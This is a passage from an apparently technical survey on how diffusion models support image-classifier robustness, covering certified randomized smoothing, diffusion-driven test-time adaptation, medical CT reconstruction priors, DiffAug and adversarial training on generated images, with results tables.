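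DensePure makes 400 denoiser calls per noisy copy, or 4 million for 10,000 copies. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that DensePure takes up to 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image. Making 4 million calls in that time would require about 1,300 per second, so the reported time is probably for a version with fewer votes.

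### Results from 2025 and 2026

Denoised images still differ from clean photographs. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) describe this as a covariate shift that the denoiser causes, because errors in the predicted noise remain in the image. They leave the diffusion model unchanged and fine-tune the classifier. They draw random noise, adjust it to increase the classifier's error after denoising, and train the classifier on the resulting image.

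The table compares this method and DensePure on ImageNet, each with the one-step results from the same tests.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, in DensePure's tests | 74.0% | 59.8% | 47.0% | 31.0% | 19.0% |
| DensePure | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| One step, in the fine-tuning tests | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| One step, classifier fine-tuned on bad cases | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

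Fine-tuning brought a smaller classifier close to DensePure's figures with one denoiser call per noisy copy instead of 400. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. Fine-tuning on ordinary random noise accounts for part of the gain, since it had already reached 68% at a radius of 0.5. Fine-tuning also means that the classifier is no longer off-the-shelf. On CIFAR-10, with 500 images and a ResNet-110 classifier, their method reached 62.8% at 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0.

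In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use one smoothed network to choose σ for each input, instead of fixing it in advance, and a second to classify the input at that noise level. They prove that the guarantee holds within the smaller of two radii, one within which the chosen σ stays the same and one within which the label stays the same. They also formalised the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker.

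On ImageNet, the fine-tuned system certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. The ordinary one-step method with σ = 0.5 certified more images at the two smaller radii (64.4% and 52.4%) but none at 2.0. Choosing the noise for each input therefore lets one system cover a wider range of radii, but makes it somewhat less accurate against small attacks.

Lei and colleagues use one network instead of a separate denoiser and classifier. They first train it to give similar representations to neighbouring points on a diffusion model's deterministic path from noise to clean image, then fine-tune it to predict labels. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet that is 5.3% higher on average than that of diffusion denoised smoothing, with one eighty-fifth of the computation. This supports the idea that denoising is a useful training objective, but the network is a classifier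 rather than a reusable prior.

Diffusion models can also contribute to certified accuracy through DiffAug training, and some classifiers built from a diffusion model have certificates of their own.

### Certifying a guided chain with differential privacy

Guided purifiers steer the reverse chain towards the input, which can restore the attack. A project at the University of British Columbia (UBC) aims to keep the guidance and still guarantee robustness. Mathias Lécuyer and Geoff Pleiss received postdoctoral funding to combine diffusion models with differential privacy, according to the UBC Data Science Institute's *Towards Solving Adversarial Examples with DP-guided Diffusion Models*. Differential privacy limits how much a random procedure's output can reveal about its input. If the output reveals little about small differences between inputs, an attacker's small change cannot affect it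 much.

Lécuyer is also an author of a paper that tests this approach, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*. The chain starts from pure noise. At each step the denoiser estimates a clean image, and the program moves this estimate part of the way towards the real input before adding noise again. Let c_t be the factor by which a change in the input shifts the image at step t, and σ_t the standard deviation of the noise at that step. Guidance at that step then uses up

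c_t²/σ_t²

of a privacy budget. The program stops the guidance before the total exceeds 1/σ², which is exactly what one noisy copy in ordinary smoothing uses. The certified radius therefore has the same formula as before. GDMP and similar purifiers have no such limit on how much of the attack the guidance can let through.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested the method on 250 ImageNet images with 20 denoising steps. The table shows the share of images that received both a correct label and a certificate of any size.

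| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One denoising step | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure with 5 votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Guided chain with 5 votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| Guided chain, then one denoising step | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

The guided chain with votes beat DensePure by only two or three images at the higher noise levels. The clearest gain is in the last row, where the program ends with a single denoising step once the budget runs out. At σ = 1.5, this certified 16 more images than one-step denoising, without any inner vote. Shpilevskiy and colleagues explain that guidance makes the image less noisy before the final step but may cause it to drift from the original. The advantage shrank at larger radii, and they tuned the guidance strength at σ = 1.0 and 1.5.

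The project also aims to protect against several threat models at once. The 2025 experiments covered only ℓ2 perturbations.

### Why better attacks do not lower these figures

A certified radius depends on a count of labels and a theorem that holds for every possible f, even if the denoiser fails on some inputs. DiffPure's robust accuracy, by contrast, depends on how good the attack's gradients are. An attacker may find small regions where the denoiser fails, but the vote is taken over many noisy copies of the input, and a small shift in the input only slightly changes the probability that a noisy copy falls in any one region.

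DiffPure also adds Gaussian noise, and the theorem allows f to be random, so a version that took a vote over thousands of runs could have a certificate too. Nie and colleagues instead measured single runs under attack.

The certificate still requires fresh noise. The proof does not cover an attacker who knows all the draws in advance and tailors a perturbation to them. That attack would probably be much harder than attacking a single known draw, because the same perturbation would have to change the label for a large share of several thousand noisy copies.

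*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. Using more noisy copies can reduce that chance but requires more computation.

### Limits of the guarantee

The certified radii are small. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. An ℓ∞ attack of a given size can have a greater ℓ2 length on a larger image, so a certificate of 0.5 rules out every ℓ∞ attack up to about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10, but only up to 0.33/255 on a 224×224 ImageNet picture. We can therefore infer little from the certified figures about robustness to the 8/255 and 4/255 attacks in the previous section. The UBC project description calls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy fundamental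 to smoothing with symmetric noise, and notes that it worsens as inputs get larger.

Certification is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with Cohen and colleagues' method takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, even without a denoiser. With diffusion denoised smoothing, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second on an A100 GPU, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. A prediction without a certificate can use far fewer copies, but the system then abstains more often. In one of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

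*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates its predictions so that the radii hold with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as locally linear, and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. Its validity presumably depends on how accurate this approximation is, whereas the original theorem does not assume local linearity.

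Finally, the certificate does not protect against most natural shifts. The brightened CIFAR-10 image from the earlier example is 8.3 away from its original on the 0 to 1 scale, more than twice the largest certifiable radius with 100,000 copies at σ = 1.0. Certifying a prediction for a foggy photograph only guarantees that very similar photographs get the same label, which may be wrong.

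## Correcting shifted images at test time

Test-time adaptation tries to correct errors that a certificate doesn't help with, such as a classifier mislabelling foggy photographs. It adjusts either the incoming image or the classifier while the system is in use, without labels for the new images. A denoiser suits the first approach because it can correct each image separately without changing the classifier.

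### Diffusion-driven adaptation

DiffPure works badly on natural corruptions. In *Back to the Source* (2022), Gao, Zhang and colleagues found that DiffPure at t = 150 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from 18.7% to 16.8%. Their method, diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), uses the same denoiser but raised accuracy to 28.4%.

Natural corruptions change an image much more than attacks do, so removing them takes more noise. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Everything to the Synthetic*, put the level needed at 500 or more out of 1,000. With so much noise, an ordinary reverse chain could easily change the subject of the picture. DDA therefore holds the coarse structure of the image in place while the denoiser redraws the detail. For an input x, the program does the following:

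1. It noises x to the chosen level.
2. It takes an ordinary reverse step and computes the current estimate x̂_0 of the clean image.
3. It shrinks x and x̂_0 to a quarter of their width and height and enlarges them again, which removes fine detail. It then adjusts the image to bring these two coarse versions closer together.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left, and classifies the result.

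Writing B for the shrinking and enlarging, the adjustment in step 3 is

x_{t−1} ← x_{t−1} − w · ∇‖B(x) − B(x̂_0)‖

where the gradient is with respect to x_t and w, set to 6, controls the strength of the pull. Both the noised image and the guidance matter. On images with shot noise, a grainy corruption, a ResNet-50 reached 19.5% accuracy when the program left out the guidance. It reached 20.7% when the chain started from pure noise and had only the guidance to follow, and 48.7% with both.

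The denoiser sometimes makes an image harder to recognise. As a safeguard, DDA can also classify the untouched image, average the two sets of class probabilities and choose the label with the highest average. A confident prediction from one image then outweighs an uncertain prediction from the other.

### A faster version with single denoising steps

DDA runs a full reverse chain for every image. Sastry and colleagues replace the chain with an ensemble of single denoising steps. Their method noises the image to nine levels, from 50 to 450 in steps of 50, and calls the denoiser once at each level. It then averages the classifier's probabilities over the nine denoised images and the original. Because the average covers both light and heavy denoising, there is no need to choose the right noise level for each image. The method took 0.5 seconds per image on an A40 GPU, compared with 4.75 seconds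 for DDA.

The table shows results from Sastry and colleagues for two ordinarily trained classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The ImageNet-C figures are for severity 5.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, clean | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C | ViT-B/16, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.87% | 76.15% | 50.75% | 83.71% |
| DDA alone | 28.35% | 58.09% | 43.60% | 67.40% |
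| DDA with averaging | 30.62% | 74.38% | 52.90% | 81.72% |
| One-step ensemble | 27.12% | 71.43% | 48.25% | 80.43% |

DDA alone lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images by 18 points, more than it raises accuracy on corrupted ones. This loss matters because it is usually unknown in deployment which images are corrupted. Averaging reduces the loss to about 2 points. The one-step ensemble also includes the original image, so the fair comparison is with averaged DDA. The one-step ensemble is less accurate in all four columns, but it does better with classifiers trained on one-step denoised images (DiffAug).

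### Stronger classifiers gain less

DDA alone helps the ResNet-50 but lowers the transformer's accuracy on corrupted images by 7 points. Gao and colleagues found the same trend in their own tests of five classifiers. DDA alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 9.7 points from 18.7%, but it left ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, at 39.3% and lowered the accuracy of the larger ConvNeXt-B by 2.8 points from 45.6%. With averaging, all five improved, but the gain shrank from 11.0 points for the ResNet-50 to 3.8 for ConvNeXt-B.

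One reason is that denoising can't add information about what a particular photograph shows. Its output depends only on the input and random noise, so at best it puts the information already there into a form the classifier can use. This helps a weak classifier, but a strong one can already use much of the information in the corrupted image and is mainly harmed by the loss of detail. On ImageNet-C, the transformer in the table leads the ResNet-50 by 33 points without adaptation, but by only 15 with DDA alone.

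Better training has a similar effect even when the network stays the same. Sastry and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, two established ways of altering training images. It reached 39.52% on ImageNet-C without adaptation, compared with 30.62% for the ordinary ResNet-50 with averaged DDA. Adding DDA alone raised its accuracy by less than a point, and DDA with averaging raised it by about 5 points. Augmentation is therefore the better first step for someone who can retrain the classifier, and it adds nothing to the running time.

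Guo and colleagues found that DDA had no overall benefit for LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They fine-tuned it to choose the right class from four options, and its average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 91.2% both with and without DDA. DDA raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 86.8% to 92.4%, but lowered accuracy on low-contrast images from 89.5% to 75.8%.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from a mismatch between denoised images and the classifier's training data, even when the images look normal to a person. Guo and colleagues passed clean ImageNet photographs through DDA at t = 500, and ConvNeXt-B's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 65.1%. They then generated labelled images with a class-conditional diffusion model, which produces pictures of a requested class, noised and denoised each one with the DDA denoiser, and fine-tuned the classifier on the results. Fine-tuning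 raised accuracy on the denoised photographs to 70.6%, recovering less than a third of the loss. Much of the remaining loss is probably due to information that the noise destroyed.

With averaging, the fine-tuned classifiers beat ordinary DDA by 2.5 to 2.9 points on ImageNet-C. For a ResNet-50, fine-tuning on one artificial image per class gave most of this gain, which suggests that the classifier learned more about how denoised images look than about the classes.

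### Which shifts a denoiser can correct

The averages hide large differences between corruptions. The table groups ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions by kind and gives results for a weak classifier (ResNet-50) and a strong one (ConvNeXt-B), each with and without averaged DDA. The ResNet-50 figures come from *SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025), which used 500 images per corruption, and the ConvNeXt-B figures come from Guo and colleagues.

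| Kind of corruption | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with DDA | ConvNeXt-B | ConvNeXt-B with DDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6.5% | 50.5% | 47.8% | 57.2% |
| Blur | 13.0% | 14.8% | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| Weather | 28.5% | 30.2% | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| Digital effects | 22.8% | 33.8% | 47.5% | 54.1% |

The three noise corruptions, which are closest to the denoiser's training task, account for about 70% of the ResNet-50's total gain. On the other twelve, its average rises by less than 5 points.

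The improvement on blur comes almost entirely from glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels and so resembles noise. ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on glass blur rose from 14.4% to 30.5%, while its accuracy on the other three blurs stayed level or fell slightly. The worst result in the weather group was on fog, where accuracy dropped from 51.5% to 41.9% even with averaging.

Gao and colleagues attribute the pattern to scale, because their denoiser removes local, fine-grained disturbances but not changes that extend across the whole image. They suggest that it treats foggy or dim images as natural because ImageNet contains some. This behaviour is consistent with the prediction from the earlier Gaussian example.

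DDA's guidance makes the difference larger. Suppose the shrinking step averages blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. Independent errors in the 16 pixels partly cancel, so pixel noise falls to a quarter of its size and the noisy and clean images look similar once shrunk. Fog is nearly uniform within a block, so averaging doesn't remove it, and the guidance pulls the output back towards a foggy picture. Guided purifiers can restore an attack in much the same way. Fog and low contrast also make the image's own detail fainter, so a given amount of noise destroys more of it.

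In an example from Yu and colleagues, a ResNet-50 labelled a frosted photograph of a fire salamander as a garden spider, but the correct label was still among its top five predictions. DDA strengthened the frost pattern, and the ResNet-50 then labelled the image "spider web", with the correct label no longer in the top 25.

No single guidance setting suits every corruption. When Gao and colleagues shrank the images by a factor of eight instead of four, a ResNet-50's accuracy with DDA alone rose from 12.0% to 19.7% on glass blur but fell from 48.7% to 40.4% on shot noise. Results also depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with the same corruptions, Guo and colleagues found that DDA raised a small network's accuracy on low-contrast images from 28.0% to 61.5% but still did not improve it on foggy ones.

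A further test used ten corruptions that other researchers had chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Averaged DDA raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4% but slightly lowered the accuracy of both stronger classifiers, for example from 47.2% to 46.3% for ConvNeXt-T.

Drawings and other renditions benefit little. On ImageNet-R, the one-step ensemble raised the accuracy of Sastry and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 36.16% to 38.49%, but the transformer's fell slightly, from 53.61% to 53.30%. On Stylized ImageNet, which gives photographs the textures of paintings, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 7.12% to 11.68% and the transformer's fell from 25.36% to 23.97%. DDA alone lowered the transformer's accuracy by about 9 points on each dataset. The coarse guidance keeps a drawing's outline and blank background. Gao and colleagues show examples in which DDA gives a cartoon some photographic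 texture, but they report no accuracy for these images.

### Updating the classifier instead

Most test-time adaptation methods change the classifier. Tent, a common baseline, adjusts it to make its predictions on each incoming batch more confident. When each batch held 64 shuffled images with the same corruption, Gao and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 37.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C with Tent and 29.7% with averaged DDA. But when the images were sorted by class, Tent's accuracy fell to 10.4%. DDA processes each image separately, so their order doesn't affect its accuracy.

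Guo and colleagues compared several methods on a benchmark of 12 such data streams, many of them unbalanced. A ResNet-50 averaged 18.3% accuracy without adaptation and 29.3% with DDA, while the best of ten methods that do not use diffusion reached 30.3%. Correcting the input is therefore useful mainly because it remains reliable when the data arrive one at a time or are poorly mixed. Updating the classifier works better with well-mixed batches.

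A diffusion model can also guide the updates to the classifier. Prabhudesai, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-TTA*, use a class-conditional diffusion model, whose denoiser takes a description c of the class as an extra input. The classifier assigns probability y_j to each class j, and the program mixes the model's class descriptions ℓ_j in those proportions:

c = Σ_j y_j · ℓ_j

It then noises the test image and measures how well the denoiser predicts the noise:

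L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² ]

The denoiser usually does better when the description matches the image, so more accurate class probabilities should lower L. The program updates the classifier's weights by gradient descent on L, then classifies the original image again. The correct class doesn't give the lowest loss at every noise level, so the loss for a single noise draw is unreliable, and the program averages about 180 draws per update. Adapting to one image takes roughly 55 seconds on an A100 GPU.

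A classifier that keeps its updates from one image to the next can improve substantially, even on weather corruptions. ConvNeXt-T's accuracy rose from 32.3% to 65.9% on fog, from 38.3% to 62.6% on snow and from 16.4% to 47.4% on Gaussian noise. When it was reset for every image, it reached only 21.0% on Gaussian noise, so most of that gain came from updates accumulated over images with the same corruption. There were also failures, such as a ResNet-50 falling from 3.6% to 2.7% on low contrast.

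The method avoids one weakness of DDA because the classifier always receives the original image, with nothing erased by a denoiser. But it does more than correct for shift. It also raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 69.5% to 77.2%, presumably because the diffusion model was trained with ImageNet's labels and some of what it learned transferred to the classifier.

In the ImageNet experiments, Prabhudesai and colleagues also updated the diffusion model. In a small test on ImageNet-R with one image per class, updating only the ResNet-18 raised accuracy from 37.0% to 38.0%, while updating both networks raised it to 42.6%. Much of the benefit on ImageNet-R may therefore depend on changing the diffusion model, so these results only weakly support the idea of one fixed, shared component.

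### Work from 2024 to 2026

Several newer methods keep the denoiser fixed and try to guide it better. *GDA* (2024) starts from a similar noising and denoising procedure. Guo and colleagues list it at 31.8% on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, compared with 29.7% for DDA. With ConvNeXt-T, the difference was only 0.6 points.

*SteeringTTA*, by Yu and colleagues, denoises four candidate images in parallel and uses the classifier to choose between them. It first lists the classifier's most likely classes for the corrupted image, enough to cover 70% of the probability. Early in denoising, it favours candidates for which the classifier keeps the probability on these classes. Later, it favours those for which the classifier gives a single class high probability. At regular intervals, it may discard weak candidates and duplicate strong ones.

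This added 0.5 points to DDA's average, too little to be convincing with 500 images per corruption. Yu and colleagues also ran a version that used the true label to choose between candidates, which no real system could do. It gained 7.3 points on noise but only 1.7 on weather and 0.9 on blur. The denoiser seems to rarely produce a well-repaired candidate for weather and blur.

DDA uses one fixed filter for every image. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes two methods that address this by changing how the guidance treats coarse and fine detail. FDD predicts filters from each input, to keep shapes and colours intact for tasks that label every pixel. FOCUS learns filters that vary across the image.

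Methods that update the classifier have also advanced. *DOME* (2026) reports 66.7% on ImageNet-C, 68.7% on ImageNet-R and 53.9% on ImageNet-Sketch, with one forward and one backward pass per batch. The DDA figures above are for other classifiers, which may account for some of the difference.

Denoising is also slow. *Tempora* (2026), a study of adaptation methods under time limits, reports that ordinary ResNet-50 classification takes about 39 milliseconds for a batch of 64, or 0.6 milliseconds per image. On different hardware, the one-step ensemble takes about 800 times as long and DDA about 8,000 times. A faster sampler cut DDA's time from 13.5 to 2.4 seconds on Gao and colleagues' older GPU, but accuracy fell from 29.7% to 27.0%.

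### When the prior has never seen such images

If the true image is unlike the denoiser's training data, the denoiser may replace real features with ones typical of that data. Researchers can see this clearly in medical image reconstruction, where they can compare the result with a known original.

A computed tomography (CT) scanner records X-ray measurements y = A·x + noise, where x is the image to be reconstructed and A describes the scanner. Taking fewer measurements reduces the radiation dose, but then many different images fit the measurements equally well. Two images with the same A·x have the same likelihood p(y | x), so by Bayes' rule their relative probability given y depends only on the prior p(x).

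In *Steerable Conditional Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Adaptation in Medical Image Reconstruction*, Barbano, Denker and colleagues (2023) reconstructed a scan of a walnut with a diffusion model trained only on artificial pictures of ellipses. They used 60 viewing angles and 128 detector pixels, which give 7,680 measurements for an image of 65,536 pixels. The diffusion model had to fill in the missing information, and small ellipses appeared inside the walnut.

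They also measured the damage on abdominal CT scans using peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of accuracy on which a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. A standard reconstruction method reached 39.55 decibels with a prior trained on abdominal scans but only 30.82 with the ellipse prior, which corresponds to roughly seven times the squared error.

Such a reconstruction can look realistic and still be wrong, which is dangerous for patients. A type of tumour missing from the training data is improbable under the prior, so the denoiser may remove it as noise or replace it with healthy tissue. Barbano and colleagues note that good performance on unfamiliar data is crucial for reconstructing images of diseases that are rare in the training set or absent from it.

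Their remedy adjusts the denoiser during reconstruction. They add trainable weights equal to 0.5% to 2.5% of the network's size and leave the original weights unchanged. At each reverse step, they tune the new weights to reduce ‖A·x̂_0 − y‖², the mismatch between the estimated image and the scanner's measurements. The adjustment raised the ellipse prior's result on abdominal scans to 33.98 decibels, still well below the matched prior. It also smoothed away some fine detail in the walnut and increased the time per image from 6 seconds to 48.

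This correction works because the scanner's A is known. The program has no such equation for a photograph taken in unknown weather. It could train the denoiser on the foggy image, as Prabhudesai and colleagues do, but that makes fog more probable under the prior. This may help a classifier applied directly to the foggy image, but it would undermine DDA, which can remove fog only if fog is improbable under the prior.

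## Training classifiers on denoised and generated images

Test-time adaptation runs the denoiser on every image the system classifies. An engineer can instead use the diffusion model only during training. Passing real training images through the denoiser has mainly helped with shifted data, while adding generated images to the training set has mainly helped against attacks.

### DiffAug step by step

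In DiffAug, Sastry and colleagues process each training image x_0, with label y, as follows:

1. The program picks a noise level t at random from the full schedule and noises x_0 to that level.
2. It calls the denoiser once, which returns the estimate x̂_0.
3. It trains the classifier to give x̂_0 the original label, using the ordinary loss −log p(y | x̂_0).

The classifier also trains on the images without denoising, with equal weight on the two losses. The denoiser is an unconditional model trained only on ImageNet photographs, so the method needs no extra data.

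At low noise levels, the denoised image x̂_0 looks almost the same as the photograph. At high noise levels, the denoiser averages over many possible images, and some denoised photographs of dogs look more like buildings. The label "dog" is then wrong, and training on wrong labels normally makes a classifier less confident about every image.

Sastry and colleagues argue that these errors do little harm because the mislabelled images also look degraded, so the classifier can learn to lower its confidence only on degraded images. To check this, they measured how evenly the classifier spread its predictions over the classes. With DiffAug, the predictions became more even as t rose. Classifiers trained without it still favoured some classes at t = 999, where the image contains no information about its class.

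A full reverse chain would remove this safeguard. It could turn the dog into a sharp picture of a building, with no visible sign that the label was wrong. This is a reason to prefer a single step, apart from the computation it saves. The label errors can still harm some classifiers. A vision transformer lost a significant amount of clean accuracy when it trained directly on denoised images. To avoid this, Sastry and colleagues also used MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

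### What DiffAug improves

The table shows accuracy without and with DiffAug. None of these classifiers used a denoiser at test time.

| Classifier | ImageNet-C, severity 5 | Clean | ImageNet-R | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.87% → 20.87% | 76.15% → 75.95% | 36.16% → 37.55% | 7.12% → 6.99% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 39.52% → 41.24% | 75.81% → 75.66% | 46.78% → 47.05% | 19.47% → 19.82% |
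| ViT-B/16 | 50.75% → 52.78% | 83.71% → 83.59% | 53.61% → 54.98% | 25.36% → 25.74% |

The gains on ImageNet-C are small, but the strong classifiers benefit almost as much as the weak one. DDA alone lowered the transformer's accuracy by 7 points. DiffAug barely lowers accuracy on clean images. On renditions and stylised photographs, accuracy changes by at most 1.4 points.

DiffAug helped most with blur, whereas DDA helped most with noise. Averaged over the classifiers, DiffAug added 4.9 points on blur, 2.5 on noise, 1.0 on weather and 0.8 on digital effects. The ResNet-50's accuracy on out-of-focus images rose from 15.0% to 23.1%, but on snow it stayed near 15.7%. This is probably because single-step denoising produces blurry images, so the classifier trains on blur. If so, DiffAug partly teaches the classifier to handle one kind of corruption rather than unfamiliar images in general.

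Sastry and colleagues also varied the noise range for a ResNet-50 already trained with AugMix. Using only noise levels above 500 raised its ImageNet-C accuracy from 26.7% to 30.3%, while using only levels below 500 raised it to 26.9%, so most of the gain came from the barely recognisable images. But the high levels lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.0% to 40.1%. Ten more epochs (passes through the training data) without DiffAug added only 0.4 points on ImageNet-C, so longer training explains little of the gain.

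Training on denoised images also prepares a classifier for images that are denoised at test time. With the one-step ensemble, DiffAug raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 27.1% to 32.2% on ImageNet-C and from 71.4% to 75.1% on clean images. It improved certified accuracy for a similar reason when Sastry and colleagues put the denoiser in front of the transformer and certified 1,000 ImageNet images. DiffAug added 3 to 7 points at each of the six radii they tested. At the second smallest, for example, certified accuracy rose from 25.5% to 32.5%.

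The effect on out-of-distribution detection was smaller. The usual score is the chance that a detector ranks a random image of an unknown class as more unusual than a random image of a known class. This score rose from 78.2% to 79.6% for the ResNet-50, averaged over four detection methods, and from 76.8% to 77.1% for the transformer with one method. Sastry and colleagues suspect that the scores rose because the classifier had learned to make less confident predictions on uninformative images.

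All of these ImageNet tests used the same diffusion model with fixed weights. This is some evidence that a diffusion model can be a shared component, although each classifier had to be retrained or fine-tuned. Sastry and colleagues did not test DiffAug against adaptive attacks such as PGD, so the only evidence of robustness to attacks comes from certificates.

### Generated images for adversarial training

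Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. With too few images, the classifier's robustness on new images eventually declines even as it learns to resist attacks on its training images, a problem called robust overfitting. Researchers first addressed this by adding real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports that these extra photographs raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.14% to 65.87% for perturbations of size 8/255. The dataset's creators later withdrew it because it contained offensive images.

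*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proposed generated images as a way to fill in the gaps between training examples. Gowal and colleagues developed the idea into a three-step recipe:

1. Train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Generate new images and have the ordinary classifier label them.
3. Run adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images.

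With 100 million images from a DDPM, robust accuracy reached 66.10%, slightly more than with the extra real photographs.

A generator can help even when it has seen only the images the classifier already has. Gowal and colleagues tested how realistic the new images need to be by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class and drawing 100,000 images per class from it. These images were extremely blurry, yet using them for 20% of each batch raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Gowal and colleagues conclude that new images help if they are varied and differ from the existing ones. For a classifier with unlimited capacity, they give three sufficient conditions: the labels are accurate, the generator doesn't produce images that fool the labelling classifier, and every realistic image has some chance of appearing. Of the four generators they compared, the DDPM covered the real distribution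 most closely.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training procedure but replaced the DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. EDM took the desired class as an input, so the generated images came with labels. With one million EDM images, a WideResNet-28-10 reached a robust accuracy of 63.35%, about the same as with 100 million DDPM images. For the larger WideResNet-70-16, accuracy rose from 65.54% with 1 million images to 67.92% with 5 million and 70.69% with 50 million. The runs with more images also trained for longer, so the increase is not due to data volume alone.

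*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used 300 million generated images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached 74.97% by training a large transformer for 10,000 epochs on Wang and colleagues' 50 million images. The table compares these results on CIFAR-10, all under AutoAttack or a slightly stronger version of it, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The networks differ, so the generated images do not account for all of the progress.

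| Source | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier best, in Gowal and colleagues' comparison | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| The same design with extra photographs | Real | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
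| Wu and colleagues | 50 million generated | 95.8% | 75.0% |

These classifiers use no randomness, so AutoAttack's difficulty with random defences does not affect the figures. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as of April 2026. Each of its top ten entries uses a classifier trained with between 20 million and 300 million generated images. The best entry that uses extra real photographs instead scores 66.56%. Wu and colleagues' unlisted result is higher than any of these. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench still lists Wang and colleagues first with 42.67%, while Wu and colleagues report 44.07%. The ranking excludes defences that use randomness at test time, so diffusion purifiers do not appear.

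A WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million generated images had 92.4% clean and 67.3% robust accuracy. An ordinary classifier of the same design with DiffPure in front of it had about 90% and 47%, but the comparison is rough because the attack was different. The adversarially trained classifier that beat the purifiers in the earlier comparison table may also have been trained on images from a diffusion model. It had the same design and the same 87.5% clean accuracy as one of the networks Gowal and colleagues trained on such images.

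### How far more images can take robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss L on test images:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the classifier and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. Higher-quality generated images lower both B and E. With a perfect generator and unlimited resources, the formula predicts robust accuracy of about 90%.

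Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, a billion times as many as their best classifier needed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, describes a similar limit for certified accuracy. Generated images raise certified accuracy by up to 8 points, but the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of images.

Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself. Three researchers on the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best classifier had misclassified. Assuming they would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. The team judged 727 images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like another class. Without these images, the classifier's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. The study was small and the labellers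 belonged to the research team, but it suggests 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 is not a sensible target.

### Learning from the denoiser's features

A denoiser also computes internal features, lists of numbers that describe the image, and a classifier can learn from these during training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, add a term to the adversarial training loss:

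L = L_adv + λ · L_align

The loss L_align is lowest when the classifier's features for an attacked image match the features that a frozen diffusion model computes for the same image with noise added. A small extra network maps between the two sets of features.

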